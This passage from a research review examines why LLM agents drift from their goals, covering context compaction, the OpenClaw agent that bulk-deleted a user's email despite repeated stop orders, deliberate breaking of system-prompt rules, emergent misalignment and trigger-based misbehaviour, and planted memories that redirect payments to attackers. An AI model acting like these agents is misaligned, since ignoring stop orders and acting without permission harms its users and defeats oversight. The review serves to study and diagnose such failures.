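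The developers also report that agents obeyed reminders more often when the reminders were labeled as user messages. They call the difference noticeable but again give no figures, and they do not say which models they tested or whether the wording and position stayed the same. If only the label changed, both versions were equally recent, so dilution cannot explain the difference. Models may have learned in training that they should respond to user messages. The paper is also inconsistent about which label OpenDev now uses for advice about errors, describing it as a user message in one part and a system message in another.

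OpenDev's harness has a separate step in which a model thinks before acting. When this step received only the most recent messages, the agent lost track of the user's original goal after 10 turns. Instruction loss is the obvious explanation, since the goal was no longer in the text the model read while thinking. The developers added a summary of the whole conversation. They regenerate it from the full history because summaries of earlier summaries accumulated errors.

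Testing OpenDev's reminders would take little extra work, because the system already detects the moments when they might help. At each of these moments, it could randomly send the reminder, a placebo message or nothing, then record what the agent did next.

### The deleted emails

The best-known case of a rule reportedly lost in a summary involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions by chat. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that the agent had started deleting her email without permission.

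Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old mail in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but the commands continued. Yue then ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

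Accounts differ on how much email the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. These accounts all trace back to Yue, so they do not corroborate one another.

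The explanation also comes from Yue, who wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the original instruction. This is plausible because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Wang and colleagues later produced unauthorized deletions in a controlled experiment with almost the same instruction. But none of the accounts includes the text of the compaction summary, and the two inboxes may have differed in more than size.

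Other explanations are possible. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to look at this one. It could have continued that pattern even with the rule still in its context. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but told another user, "Maybe I missed something". A leftover instruction of this kind would have conflicted with the rule and would partly explain the deletions.

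Windows Central reports that the agent afterwards admitted violating the instruction, apologized and saved a new rule requiring it to get approval before acting. This does not show that it still had the original rule while deleting emails, because a model can infer from an angry complaint what it should have done, or read the rule in a message that repeats it.

The model may never have read the orders to stop in time, which weakens what looks like the strongest sign that the agent was pursuing its own ends. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, some settings hold a message sent while the agent is working until the current run ends. An undated copy of older documentation in the openskynet project gives one of these settings as the default, though Yue's setting is unknown. Release notes for OpenClaw (2026) show that version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw"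 and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. Yue had sent both, and before that release the harness probably treated them as ordinary messages.

### What logs would have to record

According to OpenClaw's *Session Management Deep Dive*, the program saves the conversation, the agent's actions and every summary in an append-only file, and marks the first message that each summary left in place. Anyone with Yue's file could check whether a summary came between the instruction and the first deletion, and whether the instruction survived in the summary or in the recent messages. If the instruction was still there, instruction loss could not have caused the deletions.

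Finding that the rule was missing from the context would be weaker evidence. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries lost about 37% of limits on what the agent could touch. If the same rate applied here, the rule would be missing 37% of the time even if something else caused the deletions. It would always be missing if its loss caused them, so finding it missing would multiply the odds that instruction loss was the cause by 1/0.37, or about 2.7. Someone who had thought this explanation as likely as not would then give it a probability of 73%.

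Stronger evidence would require rerunning the agent several times from just after the summary, with the rule restored in half the runs. The log would have to contain the exact text of each request to the model, including the system prompt, any saved notes and the label on each message. A list of events is not enough because the harness can alter logged events before passing them to the model, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents service. Dated copies of the notes are also needed because the agent may change them later, as Yue's agent did when it saved the new rule.

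The log also has to record which model was used, the harness's version and settings, and both when the user sent each message and when it reached the model. Researchers also need a copy of the inbox as it was at that moment, so that the new runs face the same decision and cannot delete anyone's real email.

If an agent can look up its old history, the log must record whether it did. OpenDev saves the full conversation to a file before its most drastic form of summarization and tells the agent where to find it. If the agent opens that file, a rule missing from the summary may return to the context.

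The island recordings nearly meet these requirements. Cloos and colleagues save the world state, the transcript and the agent's memory files throughout each run, and their software can pause and resume both agent and world. They could copy an agent that has begun to idle, then give one copy a fresh session on the same island and the other a restored island with its old history. That would separate the two changes that their hourly resets made together.

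Developers would also need logs from sessions in which nothing went wrong. People post about an agent deleting their inbox, but hardly anyone notices when a summary drops a rule and the agent never has a reason to break it. Without those logs, nobody can tell whether agents that lose a rule break it more often than agents that keep it.

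## Evidence on whether an agent's preferences have changed

Of the explanations for drift, only a change in preferences predicts that drift will continue after a context reset. But a reset erases any change that exists only in the context. If a fresh instance still departs from its goal, either something outside the context preserved the change or the model had that disposition from the start.

### What can survive a reset

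| Where the cause lies | What to compare | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed by training | The model before and after training, on the same prompts without history | Only the later version goes off-goal |
| Saved memory | Fresh instances with and without the suspect notes | Only the instance with the notes goes off-goal |
| Altered environment | Fresh instances with the current files and with the original ones | Only the instance with the current files goes off-goal |
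| Disposition from the start | A fresh instance of the original model, with original files and no notes, facing the decision on which the agent drifted | It goes off-goal too |

In the last comparison, the baseline is a group of unused agents given the failing test. If they edit `payments` as often as the drifted agent does, the drifted agent's preferences probably didn't change at step 61.

Some dispositions appear only after a long history. If one of these causes the drift, a reset stops it for a while, and it returns after roughly as many steps as before. Drift caused by dilution or self-conditioning would return on the same schedule, so the timing doesn't identify the cause. A much earlier return, however, suggests that the reset didn't remove everything that causes the drift.

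The researcher must also check that the fresh instance has the same weights as the original agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that the names of closed models do not refer to fixed versions. A provider can change the model behind a name between the original run and the reset.

### Whether a shift within one context counts

If an agent ignores every reminder but returns to its goal after a reset, whether its preferences changed depends partly on how we define "preferences".

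Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use a definition that would count this as a change. They say that a model's belief has shifted when its answers to the same question differ with and without the accumulated context:

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

In this definition, x is the question, y is the answer, c is the accumulated context and ∅ is an empty context. The same definition applies to actions. After debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices in tasks that implied a position. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%.

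One argument for this broad definition is that an agent's actions matter whatever produces them. Arike and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a complex system as having goals when this helps predict its behavior, and they make no claim about the agent's internal states. On this view, if the best way to predict the coding agent's behavior is to suppose that it wants `payments` converted, it has that preference for now. People's preferences also depend on what they remember, and the context is most of what an agent remembers. If someone lost their taste for opera along with all memory of hearing it, we wouldn't conclude that the taste had never been real.

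The argument against a change in preferences is that only the model's input has changed. Given the same eighty steps of text on its first day, the model would have behaved in the same way, so the way it turns text into actions has not changed. *ContextEcho* accordingly defines persona drift as a change in observable responses, without assuming that an underlying state has changed. In its tests, the long sessions that made models talk more freely about their tastes also improved their use of tools on the same task. The researchers attribute the improvement to the task information in the sessions.

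The figures from Geng and colleagues do not settle whether the models' preferences changed. The researchers repeated the questions immediately after the discussion, so they can't say how long the shifts last, and they did not test whether a reminder would reverse them. Their main results also lack a control in which the model answers twice with no discussion in between, which would show how many answers change by chance. Chance could matter because the safety questions were ones on which two models had disagreed, so they may have been close calls.

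Measurements of a model's internal activity show that drift within a conversation can be more than a change of style. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures where this activity lies along a line associated with the model's usual assistant persona. When the researchers replayed troubling conversations with the same user messages but limited how far the activity could move along this line, the model behaved less harmfully. But a model computes its internal activity from the context, so an internal shift can disappear when the context is removed. The model with limited activity also wrote better replies early on, which gave it a better history to continue from.

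"Context-bound preference" is a reasonable name for a shift that persists despite reminders but ends with a reset, provided that the agent pursues the new goal flexibly. If the harness blocked writing to `payments`, an agent that was only repeating its earlier edits would probably fail and move on. An agent that wanted to convert the folder might ask for permission or copy the files elsewhere. There is still good reason to reserve "preference change" for shifts that outlast the context, because a fresh context is enough to remove a context-bound preference but not to undo a change in the weights or in saved notes.

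### Values the model had from the start

An agent may drift towards something its training already taught it to value. Saebo and colleagues tested this with three pairs of conflicting values. For each pair, they ran coding agents with a rule favouring one value and then with the opposite rule. They tested each rule with and without code comments arguing against it. The table shows the results with comments.

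| Rule in the system prompt | Comments argued for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send raw user records | Privacy | Strong drift in GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Make user records anonymous | Usefulness of the data | Drift in Grok Code Fast 1, almost none in the others |
| Write test passwords into the code | Security | Growing drift in GPT-5 mini and Haiku |
| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | Little drift |
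| Use a stored login check | Security | GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by step 9; the others rarely did |
| Repeat the login check for sensitive operations | Speed | Little drift |

GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted mostly towards privacy and security, which developers commonly train models to protect. But this disposition was not enough by itself to cause drift, since without the comments GPT-5 mini never broke the rule about raw records. In the login experiment, it obeyed the rule at first and broke it only as tasks and comments accumulated. The researchers shuffled the order of the twelve tasks in each run, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the increase in violations.

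The violations in the login experiment were also deliberate. The rate of planned violations, which was checked separately, rose from zero at the start to 100% by step 9. The main measure for the password rule is less reliable because it counted any code that lacked the prescribed passwords as a violation, whether the agent forgot them or refused to include them.

The comments favoring privacy may have been more persuasive than those on the other side. The most severe privacy comment said that outside auditors had found a critical problem and that the company could face major fines, while one example from the other side said only that a model had lost accuracy without demographic data. But Grok read the same sets of comments as the other two models and drifted away from privacy, telling the user that it was exporting records "without anonymization". A difference in persuasiveness can't easily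 explain why the models drifted in opposite directions, so their own dispositions probably matter.

Drift does not require such dispositions, since the older models in the trading simulation drifted both towards profits and towards low emissions. Saebo and colleagues did not test reminders or resets. A fresh agent in the same codebase could read the comments again, so a reset test would need to compare fresh agents in two copies of the codebase, one with the comments and one without.

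Conversations between copies of a model offer another way to look for prior dispositions. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The conversations began with similar meanings across models but moved in different directions for different models. When the researchers repeated selected debates three times, each model ended in a similar place each time. The general pattern was the same when they replaced the two sides of the debate with neutral participants. These results suggest that a long conversation brings out tendencies a model already has, and that those tendencies will reappear after a reset.

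One of the statistics in that paper is weaker than it appears. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and treat any value above 1 as evidence of separation. But the distance between two groups always includes the spread within each:

distance = spread of A + spread of B + (distance between centres)²

Dividing by the spread of A always gives a score of at least 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence than these scores.

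### Changed weights and examples in the context

In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers can use it to compare a change in the weights directly with a similar change in the context.

Researchers first produced this change by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original 2025 experiment, in which models trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Starting a new conversation does not remove the change, because the model still has the altered weights.

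Liu and colleagues produced similar behaviour without any training. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 broader questions. They presented the advice either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. Misaligned answers were more common when the advice appeared as earlier answers, by 30.0 percentage points for money and 31.6 points for sports. When it appeared as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The model would return to its original behaviour in a new conversation without the eight examples.

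The harmful content had an effect only when the prompt invited the model to continue it. On 35 questions unrelated to the advice, an instruction to continue the style of the financial documents raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 54.3%. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice. This looks more like following a pattern than acquiring a preference. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show the effect.

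In Gemini, an instruction could also stop the behaviour while the harmful examples were still in the context. When Liu and colleagues told the model to follow the examples, using two kinds of message, one of which claimed false authority, it gave misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message described the examples as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to 0 of 105 answers in all four conditions. That message told the model how to treat the examples, so simply restating a goal might work less well.

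A model whose weights have changed can still behave normally in a fresh conversation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. The researchers then added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

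The trigger can be an ordinary subject. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

A fresh agent may therefore behave well on general questions even if its weights have changed. This is another reason to test it on the same decision that the drifted agent faced.

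Changed weights and prior dispositions also overlap as explanations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can draw on a pattern of internal activity that the model already has. When the researchers blocked this pattern throughout one kind of fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Blocking a random pattern of the same strength only reduced misaligned answers to 4.4%. In another of the paper's experiments, however, pushing a model away from the pattern during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, so suppressing a disposition does not reliably prevent misalignment.

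### Drift carried by memory or the environment

A drifted agent can leave behind notes and files that lead a new instance away from its goal. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by what remains after the agent's message history is reset to an earlier point.

| Type of drift | What happened | What recovery requires |
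|---|---|---|
| Transient read drift | The agent changed nothing, and the cause was a one-off mistake | Going back to before the drift |
| Persistent read drift | The agent changed nothing, but the cause is still there, such as a malicious email | Going back, with a warning about the cause |
| Write drift | The agent changed something outside its context | Repairing the change as well as going back, or asking a person for help if repair is impossible |

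If the coding agent misread a test result and started planning edits to `payments`, its drift would be transient. If the drift came from a code comment that the folder was open to everyone, it would be persistent, since a fresh agent might read the comment too. Once the agent changed a file, the drift would become write drift. In the last two cases, a reset can fail to stop the drift even if the agent's preferences haven't changed.

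El Hamraoui and colleagues treat the categories as mutually exclusive and classify any drift that changes the environment as write drift. They therefore have no category for drift that both changes the environment and has a lasting cause there. For example, a misleading comment may have caused an agent's edits and still be there after someone restores the files. Recovery then requires undoing the edits and either removing the comment or warning the agent about it. The same problem arises when a drifted agent writes notes, because this changes a file and leaves a lasting cause of further drift.

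*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a particular memory is responsible for an agent's behavior by restoring the agent's state to just before an action and running it twice. One run keeps the original memories. In the other, a model rewrites the suspect memory to remove the harmful instruction and keep the useful facts. Both runs continue to the end, and the researchers record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or allowed the agent to complete its task. They repeat each pair three times and take the majority result for each outcome.

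In one example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but directs the payment to an attacker. Only rewriting the routine-looking memory prevents the theft, so someone who judged the memories by reading them would have blamed the wrong one.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, harmful memories made up only about 4% to 11% of the memories retrieved, depending on the benchmark. Replaying every task for every memory takes too long in normal use, so Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the results and had another model rewrite the memories that the smaller one flagged. In one test with memories that stayed dormant until a trigger appeared, this reduced successful attacks from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised the share of completed tasks from 11.5% to 56.1%. The agent's weights stayed the same, so its failures had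 come from the memories it retrieved rather than from a lasting change in the model.

Pan and colleagues also give both runs the same random seed, which reduces the role of chance. But they change only one memory at a time. If either of two memories is enough to cause drift, the agent will still drift when one is rewritten, so both will look harmless.

Their benchmarks use memories planted by attackers, but ordinary experience can have similar effects. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares agents before and after they accumulate memories of their own work, and finds that the memories can make them less safe. In one experiment, an agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed, which the researchers take as a sign that a particular incident can trigger the change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen when an agent saves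 interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieves them as guidance for similar tasks. If a user had praised the coding agent for fixing the test in `payments`, a saved record of that success could lead the next instance to edit the folder too.

### The missing experiment

No known study has applied a reminder and a clean reset to copies of the same drifted agent and found that both fail. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence that some agents' preferences change in a way that resists both.

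*ContextEcho* comes closest to running the test. Summarization did not reliably remove the change in how models talked about themselves, and in one session of 9,643 steps the change persisted through five summaries. But a short reminder with an example, called the anchor, restored the usual way of talking in nearly all the models tested. This suggests that the change came from the context rather than from a lasting change in the model, although the questions were about tastes rather than goals.
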